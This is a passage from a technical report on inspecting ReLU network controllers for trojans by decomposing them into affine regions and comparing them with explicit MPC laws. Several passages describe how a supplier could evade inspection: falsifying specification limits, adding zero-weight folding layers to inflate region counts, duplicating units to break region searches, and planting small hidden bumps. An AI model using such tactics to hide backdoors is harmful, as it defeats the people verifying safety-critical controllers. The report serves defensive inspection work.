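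The converse also holds. *Every Continuous Piecewise Affine Function Can Be Obtained by Solving a Parametric Linear Program* (Hempel, Goulart and Lygeros, 2013) shows how to construct a parametric linear program that produces any given continuous PWA law. The constraints of such a program depend on a parameter, here the state. For a law with m actions, the program needs at most 2m variables, and a fixed matrix turns its solution into the action.

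The proof uses the same split into two convex functions. To compute a convex function, the program minimises a variable that must be at least as large as every affine piece. The other function enters with a minus sign, so the program maximises a variable that must stay below all of its pieces. For the clipped law, the result is

minimise z₁ − z₂

subject to z₁ ≥ 1, z₁ ≥ x/2, z₂ ≤ 0 and z₂ ≤ −x/2 − 1

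and the action is u = z₁ + z₂. For example, at x = 4 the solution is z₁ = 2 and z₂ = −3, so u = −1.

The fixed matrix is necessary. Hempel and colleagues show that a law with one input that falls, rises, falls and rises again cannot by itself be the unique solution of a parametric linear program. Their later paper, *Inverse Parametric Optimization with an Application to Hybrid System Control* (2015), extends the result to any function that is the difference of two convex functions, whether or not it is piecewise affine.

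*Constructive Solution of Inverse Parametric Linear/Quadratic Programming Problems* (2016) gives another construction, based on convex lifting, which raises the regions onto the faces of a convex surface one dimension higher.

*In Proximity of ReLU DNN, PWA Function, and Explicit MPC* (Fahandezh-Saadi and Tomizuka, 2020) applies these ideas to networks. Its example converts a network with one input and four units into a law with five pieces, and then into a linear program with two variables. Hempel and colleagues describe the general construction as easy once the law has been split, but Fahandezh-Saadi and Tomizuka doubt that it can be automated. Their method for finding a network's pieces samples inputs, so it may miss small regions.

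### Why this does not make a policy optimal or safe

Being optimal for some program does not make a ReLU controller sensible. The program above, for example, contains no model of the cart. Its constraints restate the pieces of the control law, and its objective is almost arbitrary, since any positive weight on z₁ and any negative weight on z₂ would give the same solution.

A similar program produces the law u = x/2, clipped at the same limits. This law is the optimal solution of its program, but it is useless for controlling the cart because, near the target, each step changes the position from x to 1.5x and so drives the cart away. The clipped law with a planted bump, which "Screening for small regions with unusual gains" examines, is also continuous and piecewise affine, so it too is the optimal solution of some program.

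An inspector can learn something from whether a suspect policy is optimal only if the model, cost function and limits come from somewhere other than that policy, and preferably not from its supplier either. Someone who wanted a robot to stop near a doorway could write a false limit into the specification, and the trojan's behavior would then match the reference perfectly.

Even a genuine MPC law is only as safe as its specification. Karg and Lucia explain that designers choose the terminal cost and the permitted terminal states to guarantee stability and to ensure that a later plan will always exist. These guarantees depend on the model being correct, and a horizon of a few steps without such terminal conditions does not automatically provide them.

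### Borrowing the tools of explicit MPC

Control engineers have spent over two decades storing and searching lists of regions, and much of that work applies directly to a decomposed network. *A Neural Network Architecture to Learn Explicit MPC Controllers from Data* (Maddalena, Moraes and colleagues, 2020) uses the Multi-Parametric Toolbox to compute a control law for a power converter with four states and three actions. The law has 2,337 critical regions and takes up 518 kB. At four bytes per number, that is about 55 numbers per region, enough for the region's affine law and about eight half-spaces.

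Storing each shared boundary and each repeated law only once makes the list smaller. A program can find the region that contains a given state by using a binary search tree, where each step tests which side of one boundary the state lies on. A balanced tree over 2,337 regions would need about 12 tests. Karg and Lucia warn that building the tree can be impractical for larger problems. An inspector who needs to look up only a few states can check every region instead.

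Some of these tools are unsuitable for finding trojans because they are meant to run a trusted controller efficiently. Maddalena and colleagues describe methods that delete regions the system should never reach from its known starting conditions. A rare trigger may lie in one of those regions, so an inspector should not use these methods on the suspect network.

Sampling-based methods need the same caution. Xu and colleagues avoid computing the full MPC law by sampling states and finding the exact affine law at each one. From these they build lower and upper bounds on the true law, and the approximation has no error where the two bounds agree. They check this agreement statistically over a domain that surrounds simulated runs. Such a check is reasonable for a reference whose specification can be inspected, but not for a network that may contain a narrow trigger.

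The main weakness of explicit MPC is that the number of regions can grow exponentially with the number of constraints and the length of the horizon. Xu and colleagues mention a four-dimensional control law with 890 regions that was already too large to split into the finer pieces that one exact representation requires.

An inspector can avoid part of this problem by computing the reference only where it is needed. Solving the MPC problem at one state shows which limits are active there, and the formulas above then give the control law and its whole critical region. *Explicit MPC for the constrained zonotope case* (2025) further reduces the time for each region by updating earlier matrix calculations instead of starting again.

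### Comparing a network with its reference

Fahandezh-Saadi and Tomizuka suggest using an explicit MPC law to measure how far a trained network is from optimal. An inspector who has both laws as lists of affine pieces and their regions can measure this exactly. The network's law must first include any scaling and actuator limits in the surrounding code, so that both lists use physical units.

Suppose region i of the network has the law Kᵢx + cᵢ and region j of the reference has the law Fⱼx + gⱼ. Putting the half-spaces of both regions together gives their overlap, and the Chebyshev radius shows whether it has any volume. On the overlap, the difference between the two actions is itself affine:

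d(x) = (Kᵢ − Fⱼ)x + (cᵢ − gⱼ)

For each component of the action, one linear program finds the largest value of d and another finds the smallest. Whichever has the larger absolute value is the worst disagreement on that overlap, and the solver also returns the state where it occurs. The overlaps cover every state where both laws exist, so the largest disagreement found on any overlap is the exact maximum over those states. "Exact answers about controllers too large to enumerate" shows how to find the same number without listing the regions.

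A network with 10,000 regions and a reference with 2,337 would give over 23 million pairs to check. Most pairs do not overlap, and fitting a box around each region rules out many of them with a few comparisons each.

For a small example, suppose someone trains a network to copy the clipped law and gets

u = 1 − max(0, x/2 + 0.9) + max(0, x/2 − 1.1)

Its breakpoints are at −1.8 and 2.2 instead of −2 and 2. On the domain from −4 to 4, there are five overlaps:

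| Overlap | Network | Reference | Difference | Largest difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −4 to −2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| −2 to −1.8 | 1 | −x/2 | 1 + x/2 | 0.1 |
| −1.8 to 2 | 0.1 − x/2 | −x/2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 2 to 2.2 | 0.1 − x/2 | −1 | 1.1 − x/2 | 0.1 |
| 2.2 to 4 | −1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |

The network's action is always within 0.1 of the reference's, but in the two narrow overlaps the gains differ by 0.5, which is as large as the reference's own gain. Ranking overlaps by the difference in gain would therefore put these two harmless ones at the top. Narrow overlaps like these appear wherever a copied boundary is slightly out of place, so it is better to rank overlaps by the difference in action and use the gains to explain what is found.

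The wide middle overlap matters more in practice. There the gains are identical and the offset is wrong by 0.1, so the cart settles at x = 0.2 instead of its target. Maddalena and colleagues note that any mismatch around the target causes such a lasting error. They trained controllers of seven sizes on 5,000 samples from their converter's control law, and only the two largest met the accuracy they wanted. An inspector should therefore expect a copy without a trojan to differ slightly from its reference almost everywhere, and should look for places where the difference is far larger than usual.

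The comparison covers only states where the MPC problem has a solution. Outside this set, no plan satisfies all the constraints, so there is no reference action, but the network still outputs an action. Such states are rare in normal use and would suit an attacker well. The inspector should list the parts of the network's regions that lie outside the reference's domain and examine them without the reference.

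### When there is no reference

A policy trained by reinforcement learning often has no such specification. Its simulator may be nonlinear, and its reward may include non-quadratic bonuses or penalties. The optimal policy for that task need not be piecewise affine, so there may be no exact list of affine pieces to compare with the network's. Constructing an optimisation problem from the trained policy would not help, because the problem would include any trojan in the policy.

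An inspector can still approximate the simulator with a linear model around a normal operating state, choose a quadratic cost that resembles the reward, and compute an MPC law from the two. The inspector can then use this law to check whether the network's gains near that state have sensible signs and roughly sensible sizes. The check becomes less reliable further from that state, where the linear model is wrong and a rare trigger is more likely to lie.

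The physical limits of the actuators remain known, and they easily explain a region with zero gain whose constant action is the motor's maximum. They don't explain one where the motor runs at 40% of its maximum, so an inspector should find out what the network is doing there. This test requires no model or cost function, but it would miss a trojan that drives the motor at full power.

If a linear model is available, the inspector can also check whether A + BK is stable for each region, but the result applies only while the system stays in that region. A robot may cross a small region in a single step, so a law that would be unstable if it applied everywhere may do no harm there.

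## Estimating the number of regions before starting

Both a full comparison with a reference and a search for unusual gains require listing every region of the network. This could take a second or thousands of years, depending on the controller. An inspector can estimate the time from the size of the network and a short trial run.

### One hidden layer

In a network with one hidden layer and two inputs, each unit's boundary is a straight line across the plane. The first line cuts the plane in two. Each new line adds one more region than the number of earlier lines it crosses. It can cross all of them, so the second line adds up to two regions, the third adds up to three, and so on. Twenty units therefore give at most 1 + (1 + 2 + … + 20) = 211 regions.

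With N units and n inputs, the largest possible number is

C(N, 0) + C(N, 1) + … + C(N, n)

where C(N, i) is the number of ways to choose i units from N. Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*, point out that randomly chosen boundaries reach this maximum. Parallel boundaries give fewer regions.

| Units | 2 inputs | 4 inputs | 6 inputs | 8 inputs |
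|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 529 | 41,449 | 1.1 million | 15 million |
| 64 | 2,081 | 679,121 | 83 million | 5.1 billion |
| 128 | 8,257 | 11 million | 5.7 billion | 1.5 trillion |

These figures cover the whole input space, so the inspector's domain may contain fewer regions. When N is much larger than n, the sum is close to Nⁿ/n!.

### How depth multiplies regions

Second-layer boundaries can change direction from one first-layer region to the next, so the second layer can divide each region differently. In a network with n inputs, a layer of w units splits each existing region into at most C(w, 0) + … + C(w, n) pieces. Multiplying these numbers for all the layers gives an upper bound for the whole network. For two inputs and two layers of ten units, the bound is 56 × 56 = 3,136, compared with 211 for the same 20 units in one layer. The random two-layer network of this size that Vincent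 and Schwager decomposed had only 166 regions.

A deliberate design can produce far more regions than a random one. Take the two-unit function

t(x) = 2·max(0, x) − 4·max(0, x − 0.5)

As x goes from 0 to 1, t rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0. If a second layer applies the same function to t, its output rises and falls twice, and the output of a third layer rises and falls four times. Ten layers of two units give 1,024 pieces, while one layer of 20 units gives at most 21 pieces on a line. The slope also doubles with each layer, reaching ±1,024 at the tenth.

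A supplier could hide such a chain in a controller with ten hidden layers and give it a weight of zero in the output. The chain would not change any action, but it could multiply the number of regions by up to a thousand.

### Random and trained networks

Hanin and Rolnick prove that random weights rarely produce this kind of folding. For a cube of volume V in the input space, they show that the expected number of activation regions is at most

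V × (TN)ⁿ/n!

when the network has at least as many units as inputs. Here N counts the units in all layers, and T is a constant that depends on how steep the units are and how their thresholds vary. The theorem makes these assumptions:

- The weights come from a continuous distribution, and no two connections share a weight.
- The biases remain continuously distributed even when all the weights are known, and no narrow range of bias values is too likely.
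- The gradient of every unit's input with respect to the state stays moderate on average, everywhere in the input space.
- The cube is larger than some minimum size.

The theorem covers networks with one output, but giving a controller more action outputs doesn't increase the number of activation regions, which depend only on the hidden units.

A unit has to switch on and off repeatedly as the state changes to create many regions. This requires either steep slopes, as in the chain above, or thresholds that line up with the signal's small ups and downs. Hanin and Rolnick argue that random weights seldom have either property and that ordinary training has difficulty finding weights that do. Their rule of thumb for the number of regions in the whole input space is Nⁿ/n!, regardless of depth.

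Training could in principle make T much larger, so the researchers trained networks on images of handwritten digits and counted regions on planes through the origin and two training images. The count started near N²/2, dipped slightly and recovered, with no exponential growth over 20 passes through the data. It also stayed close to its starting value when they trained networks to memorise random labels, a task that should reward having more regions. But the theorem gives an average over random weights, so it does not limit an attacker who chooses the weights.

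### Learned control policies

Digit classifiers are very different from controllers. Cohan, Rolnick and colleagues (2022) studied policies for four simulated robots (HalfCheetah, Walker, Ant and Swimmer) in *Understanding the Evolution of Linear Regions in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They used 18 network shapes with 32 to 192 units in one to four hidden layers, and trained each shape five times with PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm.

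The density of the regions was measured by running a policy, joining successive states with straight lines, and counting every boundary the path crossed. A program finds these crossings exactly, one layer at a time. Along a straight line, the input to each first-layer unit is an affine function of position, so it passes through zero at most once. These zeros divide the line into intervals. Within each interval the second layer's inputs are also affine, so the program finds their zeros and divides the interval again. The density is the number of crossings divided by the path's length and by the number of units.

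Along a fixed path taken from the finished policy, the number of crossings rose by about 50% during training. Along the path the policy followed at each stage, the density of crossings fell because the paths became much longer. Paths produced by random actions had about the same density as those of the finished policy. Cohan and colleagues had expected training to pack more regions into the states a policy visits often, but found only a modest effect.

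They also drew random lines through the input space and found that the lines crossed about one boundary per unit throughout training. In a network with one hidden layer, a long enough line crosses each unit's boundary exactly once. A line therefore crosses about as many boundaries in these deep policies as in a single-layer network with the same number of units. This supports using the single-layer sum as a first estimate, although crossings along a line are only indirect evidence about the total number of regions in 17 dimensions.

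For HalfCheetah, which has 17 inputs, the sum is 3 billion regions with 32 units and about 2 × 10¹⁵ with 64. Cohan and colleagues chose network sizes that could all learn the tasks, so if a controller is too large to decompose, it may be worth asking the supplier to train a smaller one.

The results were similar for a simulated lunar lander and, after the early stages of training, for a second reinforcement learning algorithm. Networks trained to imitate a finished policy had far fewer crossings and showed no general increase in density. Cohan and colleagues suggest that different starting weights may partly explain this. A network trained to imitate an MPC law may also have fewer regions than a policy of the same size trained by reinforcement learning.

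### Inputs, width, depth and domain size

*Expressivity Saturation* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2026) gives exact region counts for small classifiers, which help to separate these effects. Before training, a network with two inputs and three layers of 32 units had about 1,151 regions with each input between −1 and 1. A single layer of 96 units can have at most 4,657 regions, and the upper bound for three layers of 32 is 148 million. With three inputs in the same range, the network had about 12,657 regions, and the corresponding limits are 147,537 and 165 billion.

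| Change | Effect on Nⁿ/n! | Observed effect |
|---|---|---|
| Two inputs to three, with 96 units | × 32 | × 11 (Qi and colleagues) |
| Doubling the width, with three inputs | × 8 | × 15 (Qi and colleagues) |
| More layers, same number of units | None | Slightly denser regions (Cohan and colleagues) |

The observed factors differ from the rule of thumb partly because the counts include only regions inside a box, while the rule estimates the number in the whole input space. The rule is accurate enough to distinguish a million regions from a trillion, but not to predict whether the work will take one day or three.

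A very small input box usually lies inside one region, so doubling its sides changes the number of regions little. For larger boxes, the number grows roughly in proportion to volume, so doubling every side multiplies it by up to 2ⁿ for n inputs, or 256 for eight. Once the box contains nearly all the places where boundaries meet, the number levels off.

### Harder tasks can leave fewer regions

It would be natural to expect a harder task to produce more regions. Qi and colleagues tested this by giving random labels to random points in the square and increasing the number of points. These are the average counts after 50,000 passes through the data, for the network with three layers of 32 units:

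| Training points | Regions |
|---|---|
| 200 | 2,436 |
| 500 | 4,229 |
| 1,000 | 3,152 |
| 2,000 | 1,925 |
| 5,000 | 621 |
| 10,000 | 41 |

The count rises at first and then collapses, which Qi and colleagues call expressivity saturation. With 10,000 points, the network failed to learn a useful boundary between the classes. The decline was milder with three inputs, where the count after 100 passes fell by about half, from 12,209 to 6,163, as the number of points grew from 10,000 to 100,000. With 5,000 points in the square, replacing the Adam optimiser with plain gradient descent also roughly doubled the count after 10,000 passes, from 452 to 962.

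The counts before training differ by only a few regions across five seeds, which suggests that the runs shared their starting weights. If so, the counts probably vary more between networks than they do in the published figures.

Random labels, unlike a control task, have no pattern to learn, and a working controller has not failed in this way. A difficult task is therefore not enough reason to expect a short list of regions. The same architecture ended up with anywhere from 41 to over 4,000 regions, depending on its training data. Even the highest count was below the single-layer sum of 4,657, so the sum was a reasonable ceiling here but a poor prediction.

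### Why no formula gives the exact number

Stargalla and colleagues, whose six definitions of a region appear in "Computing the control law and boundaries of one region", also studied how hard it is to count regions. They use two standard classes of hard problem, NP-hard and #P-hard. An NP-hard problem is at least as hard as deciding whether a logical formula has a solution, and a #P-hard problem is at least as hard as counting the solutions. Researchers widely believe that no algorithm can solve every case of either kind in time polynomial in the size of the problem.

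For networks with one hidden layer, Stargalla and colleagues prove that counting the regions exactly is #P-hard under all six definitions. Deciding whether there is more than one region is easy under all six. It is unknown whether a fast algorithm could approximate the count to within a polynomial factor.

For a network with two or more hidden layers, it is NP-hard even to decide whether there is more than one region. This holds for convex, open connected, closed connected and affine regions. It does not hold for activation regions or proper activation regions, because a network has more than one of these whenever any first-layer unit depends on the input.

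Approximating the number of regions, R, is also NP-hard under the same four definitions. With three or more hidden layers, it is NP-hard for an algorithm that never overestimates R to guarantee an answer greater than R/(2ⁿ + 1). A similar but slightly weaker result holds for two hidden layers. Stargalla and colleagues did not prove either result for proper activation regions, which are the ones an inspector lists.

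The proof turns a logical formula with n variables into a network with n inputs. Each corner of a cube in the input space represents one way of setting the variables to true or false. The network outputs zero everywhere except for small bumps around the corners that satisfy the formula, so deciding whether it has more than one region means deciding whether it has a bump. This is relevant to trojans because someone who starts with a solution can build a formula around it, and so plant a bump that others may struggle to find.

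### What this means for one controller

These results concern the worst case as networks grow. If the usual assumptions about complexity are right, no fast method works for every network, but a particular controller may still be easy to analyze. With eight inputs, for example, the cube in the proof has only 256 corners, which a computer can check almost instantly.

The units that build the bumps cut each axis at 0, 0.5 and 1, so that network has at least 4ⁿ activation regions for n inputs. With eight inputs that is 65,536 regions, which would also be quick to list, but with 20 it is over a trillion. The list can be too long to be practical even when the output has only one or two distinct laws.

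Stargalla and colleagues suggest that counting regions may be easier for networks trained by gradient descent, which seem to have fewer of them, but they leave the question open. An inspector can rely on this less for a suspect controller than for one from an honest supplier, because the suspect controller's maker may have chosen the weights to make inspection computationally demanding.

Deciding whether a network computes the same function as a trusted copy is easy if both have one hidden layer, but with two or more it is as hard as proving that a logical formula has no solution.

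### Counting crossings along random lines

The measurement that takes the least computation is the number of boundaries that a line across the domain crosses. An inspector can draw a few hundred lines between random points on the sides of the domain, add some through normal operating states, and count the crossings with the layer-by-layer method above.

For a controller with two layers of 64 units, a line with up to about 128 crossings is ordinary, and the single-layer sum is then a sensible first estimate of the number of regions. If a line has 2,000 crossings, some units switch many times along it, as in the folding chain, and the true number of regions could be far above the sum. The inspector should then find out which units these are.

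Qi and colleagues prove that a line passes through at most (w₁ + 1) × (w₂ + 1) × … affine pieces, where w₁, w₂ and so on are the widths of the layers. Here the limit is 65 × 65 = 4,225, so a higher count means the counting program has a bug.

### Running a pilot in small boxes

Next, the inspector divides the domain into equal boxes, picks some at random and lists every region that enters them. *Bounding the Number of Linear Regions in Local Area for Neural Networks* (Zhu, Lin and Tang, 2020) gives a quick upper bound on the number of regions in a ball around a given state, which helps the inspector choose the box size. The algorithm bounds how far each unit's input can move from its value at the centre. A unit cannot switch inside the ball if its input cannot reach zero. If C units might switch, the ball meets at most 2^C regions.

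The bound is useful when C is small but becomes very loose as C grows, because it doesn't depend on the number of inputs. For example, 30 units give a limit of about a billion regions, but with four inputs, 30 first-layer boundaries make at most 31,931. Zhu and colleagues found that balls around training images tended to have higher bounds than balls around random images. The pilot should therefore cover the whole domain, not just normal operating states.

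Multiplying the average count per box by the number of boxes overestimates the number of regions, because a region that spans several boxes is counted once in each. For example, the two-unit controller in the first section has three regions, but dividing the range from −1 to 1 into eight boxes gives an estimate of eight.

To avoid this, the inspector can assign each region to one box. A linear program finds the corner of the region where a fixed, randomly chosen weighted sum of the inputs is smallest, and the inspector counts the region only in the box that contains that corner. The program must cover the whole region within the domain, including any part outside the pilot box.

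Suppose a controller has eight inputs and the inspector divides each axis into ten intervals, which makes 100 million boxes. If 200 random boxes have an average of 12 regions assigned to them, the estimate is 1.2 billion regions. With a standard deviation of 30 between boxes, the 95% confidence interval is roughly 0.8 to 1.6 billion. The true total could still be higher if the sample missed a few very crowded boxes, so it is sensible to sample more heavily where the lines had many crossings and weight the results to correct for the uneven sampling.

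### Time and storage

The pilot also shows how many regions a second the inspector's own computer can process. At 6,800 regions a second, for example, the 1.2 billion regions above would take 49 hours, with a range of about 33 to 65. Yarbrough and colleagues achieved about that rate in the benchmark described in "Listing every region and checking that none is missing".

The storage needed for each region depends on what the inspector keeps. For a controller with 128 units, eight inputs and two actions, an activation pattern takes 16 bytes. The gain and offset are 18 numbers, which take 144 bytes at eight bytes each. By Gaines and Bi's result, a region has at most 16 facets on average, so storing them adds at most 1,152 bytes per region on average.

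| Regions | Time | Patterns only | Patterns and laws | Patterns, laws and facets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 2.5 minutes | 16 MB | 160 MB | 1.3 GB |
| 1 billion | 41 hours | 16 GB | 160 GB | 1.3 TB |
| 1 trillion | 4.7 years | 16 TB | 160 TB | 1.3 PB |

For a long list, keeping only the patterns is usually best, since the program can recompute each region's law and facets from its pattern. The inspector can screen each region as the program finds it and save full details only for the unusual ones.

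More computers reduce the time but do little to offset the growth in regions from extra inputs. At this rate, a hundred machines would list a trillion regions in 17 days if the work divided perfectly. They would still need almost a century for the 64-unit HalfCheetah policy, based on the single-layer estimate.

### Setting a stopping rule

The inspector should set limits on time and storage before starting. A week at 6,800 regions a second covers about 4 billion regions. If even the low end of the pilot's range is ten times that, the methods in "Exact answers about controllers too large to enumerate" are a better use of the week. If the range includes the limit, a larger pilot takes less time and storage than a failed run.

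During the run, the inspector should compare the number of regions found with the estimate. If the count passes the top of the estimated range while the number of unexplored neighbours is still growing, the estimate was too low. The inspector should stop and repeat the pilot, concentrating on the part of the domain where new regions are appearing.

An unfinished list is exact for the regions it contains but gives no information about the rest of the domain, so it is better to divide the domain into large blocks and finish each one before starting the next. If time runs out, the inspector will then know which blocks the program has covered completely. Regions that cross from one block to another will be listed more than once, which adds some work.

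## Listing every region and checking that none is missing

If the estimate fits the budget, the inspector can start listing regions. Programs do this mainly by moving from each region to its neighbours or by dividing the domain one network layer at a time. Both methods produce a complete list in theory, but the programs work with rounded numbers and can skip a region without warning, so the inspector also has to check that the list is complete.

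### Moving from region to region

Vincent and Schwager's algorithm, Reachable Polyhedral Marching (RPM), searches from neighbour to neighbour. It keeps a queue of activation patterns to explore and a record of those it has already seen:

1. Run the network at a state inside a region and put that region's pattern in the queue.
2. Take a pattern from the queue, compute the region's law and find its facets.
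3. For each facet, work out the pattern on the other side and add it to the queue if it is new.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the queue is empty.

This reaches every region because a straight line between any two states in a box stays inside the box and passes from one region to the next. If the line runs through a corner, shifting it slightly makes it cross a facet instead.

Step 3 is the difficult part because crossing one facet can switch several units. Vincent and Schwager prove that a unit keeps its state unless its boundary coincides with the facet or its input is zero throughout the old region. The program recalculates the state of each unit that meets either condition, working from the first layer to the last because a switch in an early layer changes the formulas for later ones.

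For example, suppose the search of the six-unit network in "Computing the control law and boundaries of one region" starts in the wedge where x > 0 and y > x, which has the pattern 110110. The wedge's facets lie on x = 0 and y = x. Crossing x = 0 switches unit 1 and gives 010110, and crossing y = x switches unit 4 and gives 110010.

The region 110010 also has a facet on y = 0, where three units have their boundary. Below that line, units 2 and 5 turn off and unit 3 turns on. Unit 6 also turns on, because its input was zero throughout the old region but is now −y, which is positive. The new pattern, 101001, differs from the old one in four places. Crossing x = 0 from there leads to 001001, the fifth and last region.

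The exact rule is safer than stepping a short distance across each facet and running the network to read off the new pattern, because a step of 0.001 would skip over a region 0.0005 thick.

### Why regions have few facets

A neighbour search has to cross every facet, so its running time depends on the number of facets. Gaines and Bi found that regions have at most 2n facets on average in a network with n inputs, which keeps this number manageable.

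Their proof counts the regions and edges added by each new unit's boundary. In a plane, a new line that crosses k earlier lines creates k + 1 new regions. The new line is divided into k + 1 edges, and it cuts k existing edges in two, so there are 2k + 1 more edges in total. That is fewer than two new edges per new region on average. With n inputs, there are at most n new facets per new region on average. Since every facet belongs to two regions, a region has at most 2n facets on average.

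The argument also works for the bent boundaries of deeper layers, provided the units are added in order. In Gaines and Bi's largest experiments on synthetic data, networks with five inputs and four layers of 16 units had about 5 million regions, with an average of 9.80 facets each.

The theorem covers the whole input space. Inside a box, the average number of facets per region can be slightly higher than 2n. For example, a plane can cut through all six faces of a cube and leave two pieces with seven faces each. But 2n is close enough to estimate the workload. With eight inputs, a million regions have about 16 million facets to cross, whether the network has 100 units or 1,000.

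Gaines and Bi's search finds each region's facets by solving one linear program for every unit. In a network with five inputs and 300 units, it solves 300 linear programs per region to find about ten facets.

### Dividing the domain layer by layer

The other approach starts with the boundaries of the first layer, which are flat and divide the domain into convex pieces. Inside each piece, the inputs to the second layer are affine functions of the state, so the second layer's boundaries are flat there too. These boundaries cut the piece into smaller ones, and the program repeats the process for each remaining layer.

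In the six-unit network, the first layer divides the plane into four quadrants. Unit 4 then cuts the upper right quadrant along y = x, and the other second-layer units make no cuts, which again gives five regions. This method needs no rule for switching units in later layers, because it fixes the pattern of each layer before moving to the next.

AffineLens, the program by Wei and colleagues, works this way, as does edge subdivision, a method Berzins published in 2023. Edge subdivision stores each piece as corners and edges instead of half-spaces. To add a unit, it computes the unit's input at every corner. If the values at the two ends of an edge have opposite signs, the boundary crosses that edge, and linear interpolation gives the crossing point. For example, if the values are 3 and −1, the new corner lies three quarters of the way from the first end to the second. A graphics processor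 can do this for very many edges at once.

### Searching inside each parent region

Hyperlyve, the program by Yarbrough and colleagues, combines the two approaches. They built it to check proofs that a system is stable, but it can also list a network's regions.

The enumeration begins with a neighbour search that uses only the first layer's units. Each region found becomes a parent, and a new search inside that parent uses only the second layer's units. This continues to the last layer, whose regions form the final list.

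To cross a facet, the program flips the on/off state of every unit in the current layer whose boundary coincides with that facet. If the new cell's Chebyshev radius is above a cutoff, QHull then finds the cell's facets and corners.

Each search stays inside its parent region, so searches in different parents cannot find the same region. Many processor cores can therefore search different parents at once without sharing a record of visited patterns. As soon as one search finds a region, an idle core can start on the next layer inside it.

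### Memory, early results and output

Vincent and Schwager point out that a method that finishes one layer before starting the next must keep all its intermediate polyhedra and laws in memory. RPM can write each finished region to disk and keep only its pattern. For a network with 512 units, a pattern takes 64 bytes, so the patterns for 6.4 million regions take about 400 MB. Hyperlyve can use less memory because each search only has to store the patterns inside its own parent.

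RPM and Hyperlyve also output each region as they find it, which helps an inspector looking for a single bad case. Vincent and Schwager tested this on ACAS Xu, a set of networks that give collision warnings to drones. They searched for inputs where a network reports no conflict although another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. RPM found such an input in 0.01 seconds in two networks that had them, while a layer-by-layer method took 5.5 and 6.7 seconds. In two networks that had none, RPM had to finish its search and took about twice as long as the other method. The second comparison matters more to an inspector who wants a complete list.

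The programs also differ in how they describe a region. RPM returns half-spaces, edge subdivision returns corners, and Hyperlyve returns both. Half-spaces are more compact in high dimensions. For example, an eight-dimensional box has 16 sides but 256 corners. The linear programs in this report also need half-spaces. Corners make it easy to find the range of actions in a region, because an affine law takes its largest and smallest values at the corners.

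### How long the programs take

Yarbrough and colleagues compared Hyperlyve with RPM and with Relucent, a program by Gaines and Bi. They used a 64-core AMD EPYC 7763 processor with up to 128 GB of memory and no graphics processor, and stopped any run that took over an hour. The times are in seconds and don't include starting or compiling the programs.

| Network | Inputs | Hidden units | Regions | RPM | Relucent | Hyperlyve |
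|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epidemic stability function | 6 | 24 | 284 | Wrong result | 3.0 | 4.6 |
| LunarLander policy | 8 | 128 | 734 | 3.8 | 36.5 | 4.6 |
| Lorenz stability function | 3 | 48 | 8,222 | Wrong result | 19.8 | 4.8 |
| ACAS Xu | 5 | 300 | 39,835 | 350.2 | 1,212.3 | 8.0 |
| TaxiNet (steers a taxiing aircraft) | 2 | 1,064 | 280,217 | Over an hour | Over an hour | 77.6 |
| Rejoin policy (aircraft formation) | 8 | 512 | 6,370,164 | Over an hour | Over an hour | 940.2 |

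These figures come from Hyperlyve's developers, whose main claim is that it is over 150 times faster than competing tools. That matches the comparison with Relucent on ACAS Xu, but on the same network Hyperlyve was 44 times faster than RPM.

The older programs were faster on the smallest networks. RPM was fastest on LunarLander and on a network with a single input, and Relucent was fastest on the epidemic network. Hyperlyve always took at least 4.6 seconds, which suggests a fixed overhead that is only worthwhile on longer jobs.

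Much of its advantage on longer jobs probably comes from using 64 cores. It listed about 6,800 regions a second for the Rejoin policy, or 106 per core. RPM listed 114 a second for ACAS Xu, an easier network. If RPM ran on one core, as it did in Vincent and Schwager's own ACAS Xu tests, the two programs list regions at a similar rate per core. On an eight-core computer, the Rejoin policy would therefore probably take about two hours instead of 16 minutes.

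The number of linear programs helps to explain Relucent's times. There is one for each unit in each region, so ACAS Xu needs about 12 million and the Rejoin policy needs 3.3 billion. At the same rate as for ACAS Xu, the Rejoin policy would take almost four days.

The region counts apply only to the input boxes used in the benchmark, and Yarbrough and colleagues do not give the size of those boxes. The LunarLander box is almost certainly very small, because the benchmark found only 734 regions in it, while a single layer with the same 128 units and eight inputs can have 1.5 trillion over the whole input space. Gaines and Bi tried to decompose a house-price network, also with 128 units and eight inputs, without restricting it to a box and gave up after 8 million regions. The LunarLander policy may therefore have far more than 734 regions across its full operating range.

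Vincent and Schwager's largest example combines a model of an aircraft's camera, its steering network and its motion into one ReLU network with two inputs. They do state the domain for this example, which covers positions up to 5 metres from the centre line and headings up to 15 degrees off. RPM found 93,298 regions there in 44 hours on a desktop computer. That is about one region every 1.7 seconds, far slower than on ACAS Xu, so the inspector should estimate the speed from a pilot run on the suspect network.

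### When several boundaries coincide

Gaines and Bi's search and proof both assume that the weights contain no exact coincidences, so crossing a facet always switches exactly one unit. The six-unit network violates this assumption and illustrates what can go wrong.

Suppose we run their search on that network, starting above the line y = 0. Units 2, 3 and 5 all have a boundary on that line. When the program loosens the condition for one of them, the other two still enforce it, so each condition looks redundant and the program never crosses the line. It finds three of the five regions and then stops normally, with an empty queue.

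The error can be hard to notice. If the program stores only the facets it found, two regions lose their lower edges. The region where x < 0 and y > 0 then appears to cover the whole left half of the domain, and the region 110010 appears to cover everything below the line y = x. The three stored pieces leave no gap, so every state seems to have an entry. But at x = −0.5, y = −0.25, the list gives an action of 0 and the network gives 0.25. On the square from −1 to 1, the areas of the pieces add up to 4.5 instead of 4, because two of them overlap where y < x < 0.

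RPM and Hyperlyve both allow for coinciding boundaries, but RPM returned wrong results for the two stability functions in the benchmark. Yarbrough and colleagues attribute this to many boundaries meeting at the origin. They had fixed the first layer's biases at zero, so all its boundaries pass through that point. A controller trained without these biases would have the same property, and an attacker could create coinciding boundaries by copying units to disrupt a search.

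An inspector should look for these cases before choosing a program. Two units in one layer have the same boundary if the weights and constant of one are a multiple of the other's. When units in different layers share a boundary, this is harder to see in the weights, but the inspector can find it from the duplicate conditions in each region.

### Thin regions and what lies behind them

Yarbrough and colleagues prove that their search finds every region, but their proof does not cover the program's cutoff on the Chebyshev radius. They do not report the cutoff's value. Some cutoff is necessary because rounding can make an empty cell appear to have a tiny volume.

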